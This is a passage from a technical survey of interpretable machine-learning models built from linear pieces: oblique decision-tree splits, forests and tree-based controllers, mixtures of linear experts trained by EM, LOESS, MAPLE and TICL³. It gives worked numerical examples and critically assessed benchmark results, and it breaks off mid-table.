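An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. Splits on single inputs produce box-shaped regions, which fit diagonal boundaries badly. Suppose one formula applies in a unit square when x₁ is greater than x₂, and another when it is smaller. One oblique split, on x₁ − x₂, separates the two areas exactly. A tree with single-input splits could cut the square into 25 vertical strips and then cut each strip once, at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle, but its 50 leaves would still put 1% of the square on the wrong side.

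Oblique splits make the gate harder to read. With 20 inputs, each split can have 20 weights, as many as a leaf's formula. A path with nine such splits can have 180 weights, while a path with nine ordinary splits has nine thresholds.

Roselli and Frank expected oblique splits to improve their trees. These splits nearly always lowered the error with constant leaves, generally by a large margin, but did so on only three of the 20 regression datasets with linear leaves. A likely reason is that linear leaves already capture most of the sloping patterns that oblique splits would otherwise have to approximate. Searching for oblique splits is also harder, so the solver may have found worse trees in the time it had. Single-input splits are usually the better choice for a small tree with linear leaves.

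### Unstable trees and forests

Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. If the crop's yield at dose 3 had been 3 tonnes instead of 4, the best split would have moved from between doses 3 and 4 to between 4 and 5, because two lines would then fit all six points perfectly. At a dose of 4.4, the predicted yield would rise from 3.2 to 4.4 tonnes. The advice at that dose would also reverse, because adding fertilizer would go from lowering the predicted yield by 1.5 tonnes per unit to raising it by 1 tonne per unit. In a larger tree, changing the top split also affects every split below it.

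A forest reduces this instability by averaging many randomized trees. In *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)*, Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2025) average 100 PILOT trees. They train each tree on a random resample of the data and can also limit each node to a random selection of inputs. Averaging works best when the trees make different errors, so they weaken PILOT's penalty on complex models to let each tree overfit a little.

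They tested the forest on 136 regression datasets and divided each method's R² by the best R² on that dataset. These are the averages:

| Method | Average relative R² |
|---|---|
| RaFFLE, tuned | 0.99 |
| RaFFLE, default settings | 0.96 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.92 |
| One PILOT tree, default settings | 0.91 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 0.90 |
| One CART tree, default settings | 0.64 |
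| Ridge regression, tuned | 0.59 |

A single PILOT tree came close to a random forest, which is a strong result for a model that people might be able to read. Its win over XGBoost is less certain because the search for XGBoost's settings covered only tree depth and the share of inputs per node, although the learning rate and number of trees also matter a great deal. Raymaekers and colleagues did not include neural networks in this comparison or their earlier one, and neither did Roselli and Frank.

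A forest of linear model trees is still piecewise affine. For any input, each tree supplies one affine formula, and the average of these formulas is also affine, so a reader can still see the exact coefficients for a single prediction. But in a forest of 100 trees, understanding why those coefficients apply means following 100 paths. Listing all the regions is impractical because each combination of leaves can give a different formula, and even two trees with ten leaves each can produce up to 100 combinations.

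### Trees as controllers

A controller repeatedly reads a machine's state and chooses an action. A tree with constant leaves can choose only from a fixed list of actions, which limits it when the action is a continuous force. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a tree imitating a neural network that balances a pole. The network holds the pole upright, while the tree keeps it swinging within bounds and can switch rapidly between pushing left and right. With an affine function in each leaf, the force can shrink smoothly as the pole approaches the vertical.

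In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained such trees by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Gradient descent can't adjust a hard yes-or-no split directly, as Fiat and colleagues found with their gates, so earlier researchers had trained a soft tree, which blends all its leaves, and then converted it to a hard one. The conversion could ruin the controller. On a pole-balancing task, it cut one tree's score from 1,000 to 5.

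Paleja and colleagues use hard splits during training, so each node sends the state entirely left or right. A node has a weight for every input but uses only the largest. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights 2 and 1, and the constant 1. The node keeps the first weight and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the state goes left. This rule simplifies to x₁ > 1/2. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of a soft version of the same node. Each leaf similarly keeps only its most important inputs, often one to three.

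The six tasks were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, keeping a car in a curving lane, and smoothing traffic on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure-of-eight road. The trees had 2 to 16 leaves with linear controllers. The three networks ranged from one about as small as the trees to one of the size that people usually train for such tasks. These are the average returns, or total rewards, over five training runs, with the number of parameters in brackets:

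| Task | Tree, two inputs per leaf | Tree, all inputs in each leaf | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 1,000 (29) | 1,000 (13) | 1,000 (79) | 1,000 (121) | 1,000 (67,329) |
| Lander | 258.4 (101) | 300.5 (165) | 231.6 (110) | 288.7 (222) | 298.5 (68,610) |
| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 476.6 (253) | 474.7 (127) | 467.9 (407) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 120.7 (765) | 121.8 (151) | 121.8 (709) | 121.7 (77,569) |
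| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,248.6 (2,189) | 646.4 (221) | 1,239.5 (3,266) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
| Figure of eight | 1,088.6 (125) | 994.1 (509) | 868.4 (103) | 1,077.7 (1,021) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

The trees perform well against neural networks. Paleja and colleagues report that they outperform networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, but both figures depend on which networks are used for comparison. The 33% is the best tree's lead on the multi-lane ring over the average of the three networks, two of which did badly there. Its lead over the best network was about 3%. The reduction in parameters is relative to the large network, and these tasks rarely need one that large. On the lander, the medium network beat the two-input tree and had only 222 parameters. The small network is a more informative comparison because it had about as many parameters as the two-input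 tree on most tasks. The tree did clearly better than the small network on three tasks and worse on one.

Linear leaves were not always necessary. On the figure of eight, a tree with 16 constant leaves, trained to imitate the large network, had the highest score of all, 1,113.8.

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) added simulations of two American motorways and a study with 34 people, who rated the trees easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks.

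Later researchers confirmed that trees can match networks on small tasks. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tree controllers outperformed networks on a pole-balancing task and a small grid world. Training is still delicate, because changing a split near the top can disrupt the whole controller, as *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports. Its method gathers more experience between updates as training proceeds to keep the process stable. Exact search is no easier for controllers than for predictors. According to *dtControl2+ε* (2026), one method that finds the best tree of a given size does not scale beyond depth 3 (eight leaves). The paper's own method instead accepts a small, controlled loss of performance to get a smaller tree.

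Harder tasks need larger trees. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) tested several kinds of tree with linear leaves on a simulated two-legged robot. The scores of Paleja and colleagues' trees varied strongly with depth. Another earlier design scored 112, 163 and 244 at depths of 6, 7 and 8. The paper's own trees, which use oblique splits, scored above 300 at all three depths. A tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves, and this robot has 24 inputs and four motor commands. If every leaf uses every input, the leaves alone hold 6,400 coefficients.

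## Mixtures of linear experts

In a mixture of experts, every sub-model, or expert, contributes to every prediction, with weights set by a gate. Because this gating is soft, gradient descent can train the gate directly, which it can't do with a tree's yes-or-no splits. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) trained small networks this way, and the procedure divided a vowel-recognition task into parts that very simple networks could solve. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) used linear experts.

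### The softmax gate

With K linear experts, write f_k(x) = a_k x + b_k for the output of expert k. The mixture predicts

f(x) = g₁(x) f₁(x) + … + g_K(x) f_K(x),

where the weights g_k(x) are positive and add up to 1. A softmax gate computes them from affine scores s_k(x) = v_k x + c_k:

g_k(x) = exp(s_k(x)) / (exp(s₁(x)) + … + exp(s_K(x))).

For example, two experts with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. PARC's general gate uses the same kind of scores but applies only the highest-scoring formula. The region where a given expert has the largest weight is therefore convex with flat sides, as in PARC. Jordan and Jacobs also arranged gates in a soft version of a tree with oblique splits, where each gate divides its weight among the branches below it.

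Many large language models contain "mixture-of-experts" layers, but these are designed to save computation and don't make the model readable. Their experts are neural networks that work on the model's internal features, and the gate runs only a few of them at a time. Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* that this lets a network grow efficiently.

### Training by expectation-maximization

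Training treats the gate's weights as probabilities. It assumes that a single expert produced each training example, and that the target y is that expert's output plus random noise with standard deviation s. Expectation-maximization (EM) then repeats three steps:

1. Assign responsibility. Expert k's share of an example, h_k, is proportional to g_k(x) exp(−(y − f_k(x))²/2s²), and the shares add up to 1. An expert gets a large share if the gate favours it and its prediction is close to the target.
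2. Refit the experts. Each one runs a linear regression on all the examples, weighted by its shares.
3. Refit the gate, so that its weights match the shares as closely as possible.

The crop from the discussion of trees, which yields 1, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 1 tonnes at doses of 1 to 6, shows how this works. Suppose one expert starts with the rising line x and the other with the falling line 7 − x. The gate starts with equal weights everywhere, and s stays at 1 tonne. At dose 3 the yield is 4, while the rising expert predicts 3 and the falling expert predicts exactly 4. The rising expert's share is therefore 0.61/(0.61 + 1) = 0.38, where 0.61 is exp(−½). These are its shares over the first four rounds:

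| Round | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first round puts doses 3 and 4 mostly with the wrong experts. The gate corrects this because its scores can only rise or fall steadily with the dose. To match the clear cases at doses 1, 2, 5 and 6, it has to give the rising expert a weight of 0.69 at dose 3, which outweighs the falling expert's better fit there in the second round. Later rounds make the gate steeper and bring the experts closer to 1.5x − 2/3 and 59/6 − 1.5x, the two formulas of the best tree.

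PARC is closely related to this procedure. With its general gate and a trade-off weight of 2s², PARC reassigns each point by minimizing the negative logarithm of g_k(x) exp(−(y − f_k(x))²/2s²), up to a constant factor. It therefore gives the whole point to the expert with the largest share. Like PARC, EM can stop at a local optimum, but it has a similar guarantee that no round makes the training data less probable under the model.

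Gradient descent can train the same model in small steps. For each example, it changes a_k in proportion to h_k(y − f_k)x and v_k in proportion to (h_k − g_k)x. At dose 3 in the first round, the rising expert's coefficient would increase by 0.38 × 1 × 3 ≈ 1.13 times the learning rate. In *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures*, Jordan and Xu (1993) report that early gradient methods trained mixtures no faster than ordinary layered networks, and that EM was significantly faster. They also prove that each EM update points partly along the gradient, so EM amounts to rescaled gradient ascent.

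In EM, the experts' regressions have exact solutions, but fitting a softmax gate takes an inner loop of repeated approximations. Xu, Jordan and Hinton, in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, found that this loop could diverge unless they adjusted its step size. Their alternative gate gives each expert a centre and a spread in the input space, and EM can compute both directly. In a test on 1,000 points from two parallel lines, both gates needed about 15 rounds, but the new one took 1.4 million arithmetic operations and the old one 5.3 million. If all the experts have the same spread and are equally common, the expert with the nearest centre gets the most weight, so this gate is a soft version of prototypes.

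### The slope of a blend

A soft mixture is not piecewise affine, because its weights change smoothly with the input and its graph therefore curves everywhere. If a softmax mixture were affine on even a small region, it would be affine everywhere, because it is built from exponentials and affine functions.

This matters for anyone who reads the coefficients. At a given input, software can average the experts' coefficients using the gate's weights and display the result, Σ g_k a_k. Together with the averaged constants, these coefficients reproduce the prediction exactly. But they do not give the effect of changing an input, because the weights change too. The true slope is

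Σ g_k a_k + Σ g_k v_k (f_k − f).

The second sum is the effect of the changing gate. It is large where the experts' outputs differ and the gate shifts weight between them.

Suppose a model prices houses by age alone, with x in decades and prices in tens of thousands of euros. The expert for modern houses predicts 10 − x, and the expert for period houses predicts 20 − x. The gate gives the period expert a weight of 1/(1 + exp(5 − x)), which reaches one half at fifty years. At that age the experts predict 5 and 15, so the mixture predicts 10. Both experts have a coefficient of −1, so the blended coefficient is also −1. A reader would conclude that an extra decade lowers the price by €10,000. But the gate's weight is also changing, at a rate of ¼ per decade, so the true slope is −1 + ¼ × (15 − 5) = 1.5. The predicted price is therefore rising with age, at €15,000 per decade.

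One remedy is to sharpen the gate by multiplying all its scores by a constant. The period expert's weight currently rises from 1% to 99% over about 92 years of age, and multiplying the scores by 10 shortens this to about nine years. The blended coefficient is then nearly right outside that range, but the error inside it is worse because the slope at fifty years is now 24. A perfectly sharp gate makes the model piecewise affine, and the price jumps from 5 to 15.

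Another remedy is a sparse gate, which sets all but the few largest weights to zero. The reader then has fewer formulas to follow, but the slope is still wrong wherever two or more experts have nonzero weights.

Both remedies also remove some of the statistical advantage of soft gating. Jordan and Jacobs point out that dividing the data makes each formula less certain, because a line's slope is harder to estimate when the points are close together. A soft gate reduces this uncertainty by letting examples from neighbouring regions contribute to the estimate, which a hard gate prevents.

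### Using one expert at a time

Ismail and colleagues train a soft mixture but use only the most probable expert for each prediction. With linear experts and a linear gate, the final model is piecewise affine and its coefficients are exact within each region. Each expert therefore has to be accurate on its own. Training on the squared error of the experts' weighted average would not ensure this, because their errors can cancel. Ismail and colleagues instead use gradient descent to minimize the negative logarithm of the likelihood that EM maximizes, which compares each expert with the target separately.

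Training can also collapse if a few experts get most of the weight early, because they then improve faster and attract still more weight while the others learn almost nothing. Ismail and colleagues add a penalty for experts that are hardly used, without forcing all experts to have equal shares. Other terms reward experts for making different predictions and, for time series, discourage the gate from switching experts at every step. After training the experts and the gate together, they freeze the experts and train the gate alone.

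They tested the effect of leaving out these parts on sales data from the Rossmann chain of shops. With a linear gate, the root mean squared error was 1,299 for the full method and between 1,316 and 1,482 with one part missing. With a neural gate, the corresponding figures were 671 and between 702 and 844. The full method's results varied by almost 100 between runs, which shows that training remains unstable and means the smaller differences may be due to chance.

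### Linear and neural gates

A neural gate replaces the affine scores with the outputs of a network. The Rossmann results depend heavily on whether the gate is affine or neural. The data have 30 inputs, and each mixture had 20 interpretable experts, either linear models or shallow soft trees. In some versions, a first gate could send an example to a pretrained neural network instead of the interpretable experts.

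| Gate | Experts | Share of predictions from interpretable experts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One linear regression | 100% | 1,499 |
| Linear | Linear | 100% | 1,299 |
| Neural | Linear | 100% | 671 |
| Linear | Soft trees | 100% | 821 |
| Neural | Soft trees | 100% | 548 |
| Linear | Linear, plus a network | 18% | 453 |
| Neural | Linear, plus a network | 32% | 507 |
| None | One neural network | 0% | 458 |

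A mixture of linear experts closes 79% of the gap between a single linear regression and the network when its gate is neural, but only 19% when its gate is linear. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the neural gate, which is not interpretable.

With a neural gate, a reader can still see the exact formula behind a prediction, but not why that formula applied or how much the input can change before a different one applies. The formula alone may explain very little. In an extreme case, a loan model could have one expert that always outputs "accept", another that always outputs "refuse", and a neural gate that chooses between them. Both experts would be readable, but the model would be an ordinary neural classifier.

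The neural gate also led to a misleading expert in a test on artificial data. The data had three groups, and in each group the target equalled a different one of three inputs. With a linear gate, each expert gave the most weight to the right input, but with a neural gate the expert for the first group wrongly gave the most weight to the second input.

Even a linear gate takes some work to interpret. In the Rossmann model, the gate also receives each expert's most recent error, so each of its 20 scores has 50 coefficients. The gate therefore has 1,000 coefficients, compared with 600 in the linear experts.

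A smaller model for electricity use has two experts and takes three past values as inputs. The experts' formulas are almost the same. If all three past values are 1, one predicts 0.831 and the other 0.819, so the choice between them hardly matters. A reader can also see a flaw in the gate's coefficients on past errors, which make the gate more likely to choose an expert that has recently made a large error.

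On other data, using a linear gate reduced accuracy little or not at all. For predicting FICO credit scores, a mixture with interpretable experts and an interpretable gate had an error of 3.370, close to a neural network's 3.324 and well below the 4.344 of a single regression. Ismail and colleagues also compared mixtures of ten linear experts with four kinds of neural network on forecasts of electricity use, climate and transformer temperatures. Across 27 combinations of dataset and forecasting horizon, the linear gate had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 16, the neural gate in 14, and the best of the networks in three. But a single linear regression beat all four networks in 18 of the 27, so these results mostly show that the series suited linear models.

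Ismail and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people, who saw an input and an explanation and judged whether a change would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it the same. They were right 69% of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42% of the time with explanations of a neural network from SHAP, a common method for explaining a trained model. But the mixture in this study had a linear gate, and its error on the sales data was nearly three times the network's.

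### Experts of different kinds

If linear experts with a linear gate are too weak, we can strengthen the experts and keep the gate readable. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) combines three kinds of classifier. A shallow decision tree handles box-shaped regions, a linear support vector machine separates classes with a flat boundary, and quadratic discriminant analysis fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, which gives curved boundaries. The design extends an earlier mixture in which every expert is a decision tree.

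Training follows EM but replaces the gate's inner loop with a linear regression. The regression predicts the differences between the experts' shares and the gate's current weights, and the gate moves in that direction. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this step never worsens the gate's fit to the shares if the learning rate is below 2. The proof does not cover the quality of the final model.

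They measured accuracy on eight real datasets, mostly averaging over ten random divisions into training and test data. Both mixtures used trees of depth 2 or 3, and the table gives the better result for each:

| Dataset | Random forest | Mixture of decision trees | Heterogeneous mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Gym | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
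| Adult | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wine | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Voting records | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Sonar | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Rice | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The two mixtures never differ in accuracy by more than about 0.01, which is within the variation between runs on most of these datasets, so adding different kinds of expert made little difference here. The random forest is clearly better on wine and sonar.

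The gains were larger on some of the eight artificial datasets. On one with four elongated clusters, the heterogeneous mixture scored 0.69, while the random forest and the mixture of trees both scored 0.64. But on every artificial dataset where the heterogeneous mixture beat the mixture of trees by more than 0.01, the gate assigned all the examples to quadratic discriminant analysis, so that model alone would have done just as well. Chatterjee and colleagues think such a collapse may be useful, because the modeller can learn from it that a simpler model is enough.

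Their scoring also slightly favours the new method, because when one expert handled more than 90% of the examples, they also trained that expert separately and reported the higher of the two accuracies. They describe each region by its dominant expert, but the model averages the class probabilities of all three experts, so the dominant expert's rule does not always explain the prediction.

### Experts for single inputs

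*Neural Additive Experts*, by Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), keeps the soft gate and limits the inputs each expert receives. It starts from an additive model, which predicts by summing a separate contribution from each input. An additive model is easy to plot, with one curve per input, but it cannot represent interactions between inputs. For example, a single curve for garden size cannot show that a garden adds more to the price of a house in the city than in the country.

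Xiong and colleagues give each input several experts, four in their main experiments, each with its own curve. Each expert takes only its own input, and a gate that takes all the inputs sets the experts' weights. For example, garden size could have a steep curve and a shallow one, and the gate could give the steep curve more weight for city addresses. At any garden size, the garden's contribution lies between the lowest and highest curves, whatever the rest of the house is like.

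A penalty with strength λ pulls the curves for each input together. When λ is very large they coincide, the gate no longer matters, and the model is additive. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variation in an input's contribution that the input itself explains, averaged over the inputs. On house prices in California they found this trade-off:

| λ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
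| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Raising λ to 1 barely reduces accuracy, but the last steps to a fully additive model reduce it a lot. For comparison, an ordinary neural network had an error of 0.501, XGBoost 0.443, a neural additive model with one curve per input 0.572, and a linear regression 0.735. With λ at 0.1, the new model had a better average score than the neural network on five of six datasets and came close on the sixth.

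These results are strong, but the experts are not linear. Each input first passes through a neural network with several layers, so its curves can have almost any shape. The gate is also hard to inspect because it has a separate block of weights for every pair of inputs, yet Xiong and colleagues count one plot per input as the full explanation. Even with only eight inputs, the extra experts and the gate add about 37,000 parameters to the one-curve model. The slope problem also remains, because changing a house's longitude alters longitude's contribution and can shift the weights for every other input.

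Xiong and colleagues also tried a harder gate, which picks a fixed number of experts for each input and averages them equally, so the weights stay constant until the selection changes. With 16 experts per input and two in use, the error was 0.460 with the soft gate and 0.486 with the harder one. The harder gate nearly matched the soft gate's best error (0.451 against 0.447), but it needed 64 experts per input with 16 in use, while the soft gate needed eight with four in use. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 experts from 64, and each can give a different curve.

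## Linear models fitted afresh for each query

Locally weighted regression stores the training examples. For each query, it fits an affine function to the nearby examples, makes one prediction, and discards the function. A mixture, by contrast, keeps a fixed set of experts and changes only their weights. Dietterich, Wettschereck and colleagues describe methods like locally weighted regression as "lazy", because they put off the analysis until a query arrives, and "local", because they use only the examples near the query.

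### One fit by hand

Cleveland and Devlin (1988), in *Locally Weighted Regression*, describe the best-known version, LOESS, for data with several inputs. It takes four steps for each query:

1. Find the q stored examples nearest to the query, and let D be the distance to the furthest of them.
2. Give an example at distance r the weight (1 − (r/D)³)³. This is 1 at the query itself and falls smoothly to 0 at distance D. Examples further away also get 0.
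3. Choose the coefficients a and the constant b that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ w_i (y_i − a x_i − b)².
4. Evaluate ax + b at the query, and discard a and b.

Take the crop from the earlier examples again. Suppose the query is a dose of 2.5 and q is 5. The fifth-nearest example is at dose 5, so D is 2.5:

| Dose | Yield | Distance from 2.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
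| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |

The best line is 1.18x − 0.12, which predicts 2.83 tonnes. As in a soft mixture, the coefficient only approximates the slope of the predictions.

For a query at 3.5, the weights move one dose to the right. The best line is then flat and predicts 3.34 tonnes, although the crop yielded 4 tonnes at both neighbouring doses. A straight line can't follow a peak, so it averages the top with the lower yields on either side. LOESS can also fit a quadratic, which predicts 4.25 tonnes here. Cleveland and Devlin had the same difficulty with linear fits when they mapped velocities across a spiral galaxy. Local quadratic fits, each using 40% of the data, followed the peaks and troughs well. Local linear fits followed them only when each used about 10%, and the resulting surface was very noisy.

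LOESS offers another kind of explanation, in terms of examples. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the stored targets, and the weights in this sum don't depend on the targets. At dose 2.5, the prediction is

0.165 × 1 + 0.335 × 2 + 0.335 × 4 + 0.165 × 4 = 2.83.

If the yield at dose 3 had been a tonne higher, the prediction would have been 0.335 tonnes higher. A reader can therefore see exactly how much each past harvest contributed.

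### The training set is the model

The crop's linear model tree stores five numbers, one threshold and two for each formula. LOESS stores twelve, all six doses and all six yields. With n examples and d inputs, LOESS stores n(d + 1) numbers, the same number needed to store the affine functions of an explicit PWA model with one region per training example. For 1,600 examples with 20 inputs, that is 33,600 numbers.

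We can't write LOESS out as a list of formulas either, because its smooth weights make the coefficients change continuously from one query to the next. If all q nearest examples had equal weight, the coefficients would change only when an example entered or left the neighbourhood. The model would then be piecewise affine, with one region for every set of q examples that can be nearest to some query, and its boundaries would be flat for the same reason as between prototypes. But Cleveland and Devlin found that equal weights perform poorly, because the sudden change at the edge of the neighbourhood makes the surface rough. This roughness is almost always noise, and smooth weights avoid it.

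*Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997) surveys how this approach works in practice. Training takes almost no computation, since it only stores the data, and a new example can't affect predictions far away from it. Most of the computation happens at prediction. On a 33 MHz processor, their program took about 15 milliseconds per query to search 1,000 stored examples with ten inputs and fit a linear model. The survey also cites a 1996 comparison on several benchmark problems. Local regression beat neural networks on half of them, so linear models fitted for a single query were serious competitors to the networks of the time.

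The main weakness is the measure of distance. Cleveland and Devlin typically divide each input by its standard deviation, so an input unrelated to the target counts as much as one that determines it. More inputs also leave fewer examples close to any query. Atkeson and colleagues point out that the distance and the formula can use different information. For example, a model of heart-attack risk could pick neighbours by nationality and fit a formula to age, height, weight and blood pressure. Later methods learn the measure of similarity from the data.

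### MAPLE: neighbours from a forest

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, take the weights from a random forest. Their method, MAPLE, treats two houses as similar if the forest's trees often put them in the same leaf. The trees split on inputs that help predict the price, so irrelevant inputs have little effect on which houses count as neighbours.

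MAPLE weights the training examples by finding the query's leaf in each tree, dividing a weight of 1 equally among the training examples in that leaf, and averaging over the trees. Suppose there are two trees, and the query shares its leaf with four training houses in one and five in the other. A house in both leaves gets a weight of ½ × (¼ + ⅕) = 0.225. A house in only the smaller leaf gets 0.125, and one in only the larger leaf gets 0.1. MAPLE then fits a linear regression using these weights, whereas an ordinary forest would predict the weighted average price.

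MAPLE also limits the inputs in the formula. It ranks them by how much they reduce the error when a tree uses them for its top split, then keeps the highest-ranked ones, with the number chosen to work best on held-out data.

These weights change only when the query moves to a different leaf in some tree. MAPLE is therefore piecewise affine, and its coefficients are exact slopes within each region. However, as with a forest of linear model trees, listing all the regions is infeasible.

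Plumb and colleagues tested MAPLE on eight datasets, using weights from random forests and from boosted trees. They scaled each target to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1:

| Dataset | Linear regression | Random forest | MAPLE with forest | Boosted trees | MAPLE with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel consumption | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.381 | 0.392 | 0.377 |
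| Communities | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| Crimes | 0.327 | 1.012 | 0.331 | 0.968 | 0.295 |
| Day | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
| Happiness | 0.001 | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.344 | 0.001 |
| Housing | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.419 | 0.395 | 0.404 |
| Music | 0.935 | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.658 | 0.849 |
| Red wine | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.779 |

Plumb and colleagues conclude that MAPLE is at least as accurate as the trees it is built on, except on the music data. The largest gains, on Crimes, Day and Happiness, are weak evidence for local fitting. A single linear regression does about as well as MAPLE on those datasets, so the trees do worse there because their leaves predict constants. The gains on car fuel and housing are stronger evidence, and they are clearer against the forest than against boosted trees. On Communities, the formulas used an average of 54 of the 103 inputs,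 too many for most readers to follow.

### When a zero coefficient misleads

Plumb and colleagues point out that a formula with every coefficient set to zero and the constant set to the model's prediction matches that prediction exactly but is useless as an explanation. To detect such cases, they test how well the formula for one query predicts the model's output at nearby points. By this measure, MAPLE's formulas for car fuel consumption had an error of 0.042. On the same predictions, the error was 0.178 for LIME, a popular method that explains a trained model by fitting a linear formula to its outputs around the query.

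A single zero coefficient can also mislead. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than €30,000 and treats everyone above that alike. Nearly all the forest's trees will split close to €30,000, so an applicant who earns €31,000 shares leaves almost entirely with people above the limit. Income makes no difference within that group, so the local formula gives it a coefficient of about zero, even though income decided the application.

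The weighted examples can reveal the problem. If the neighbours' incomes run from just under €31,000 to far above it, the query is near the edge of its neighbourhood, which suggests a sudden change nearby. To check for this, Plumb and colleagues recommend plotting each input's values among the neighbours. It is safest to read MAPLE's coefficients alongside the examples used to fit them.

### TICL³: neighbours from a pretrained network

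A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. These networks are among the most accurate predictors for tables, but their many layers make it hard to tell what each input contributed to a prediction.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use such a network, TabICLv2, to guide a linear model. They call the method TICL³. It leaves the network's weights frozen and prepares two things in advance:

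1. A bank of reference rows. TICL³ divides the training rows into five groups. For each group, the network receives the labelled rows of the other four and outputs class probabilities for every row in the group, along with a list of internal features called a representation. No row's own label affects its entry in the bank.
2. A shared linear model. TICL³ fits one affine function per class to all the rows. The targets are the network's probabilities, not the true labels.

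For each query, it then takes four more steps:

1. Run the network on the query, with the whole training set as labelled context, to get the query's representation.
2. Find the 400 training rows with the most similar representations, and weight them by exp(s/0.1), where s is the cosine similarity. A row with a similarity of 0.9 gets 2.7 times the weight of a row with 0.8.
3. Fit a second linear model to the shared model's errors on these rows, meaning the differences between the network's probabilities and the shared model's scores.
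4. Add the two models' coefficients and constants, and use the resulting formula to compute the class scores.

Both fits use an elastic net, a linear regression with penalties on the absolute values and squares of the coefficients. The absolute-value penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

For example, suppose the shared formula for one class is 0.5 + 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, and the correction near a query is 0.05 − 0.3x₁. Their sum is the final formula, 0.55 − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. Increasing x₁ lowers the score in this neighbourhood, although it raises the score in the shared model. If the query is (1, 2), the score is 0.65. If both inputs average zero in the training data, the reader sees a baseline of 0.55, a contribution of −0.1 from x₁, and one of 0.2 from x₂.

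### A bound on the error

Eisenberg and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between these scores and the network's own probabilities. It assumes that the shared model's error at each neighbour differs from its error at the query by at most LΔ + ε. Here Δ is the distance to the furthest neighbour, measured between representations scaled to length 1, and L says how quickly the errors can change with that distance. The term ε allows for the network having received slightly different labelled rows for the bank and for the query. The difference between the scores and the probabilities is then at most

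(LΔ + ε)(1 + r/√(α(1 − ρ))),

where r is the distance from the query to the weighted average of its neighbours, measured in the processed inputs. The constants α and ρ set the penalties.

The proof has two parts. If the correction were the neighbours' average error, it would be wrong by at most LΔ + ε. The fitted line passes through the weighted average of the neighbours, so its slope adds an error of at most r times the size of the coefficients. The penalty limits that size because the chosen line's penalised fitting error can't be higher than a flat line's.

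The bound is loose. With the standard settings, α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.25, the second factor is about 1 + 11.5r, or 12.5 when r is 1. A flat correction has a smaller bound, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the slope to improve accuracy. The theorem also compares TICL³ only with the network, which may be wrong.

### Accuracy against trees and networks

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ on four collections of classification datasets, which gave 386 evaluations when a dataset counts once for each collection that contains it. They used at most 1,600 training rows and 400 test rows. These are the average accuracies in percent, with the number of datasets in brackets:

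| Method | Kind | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
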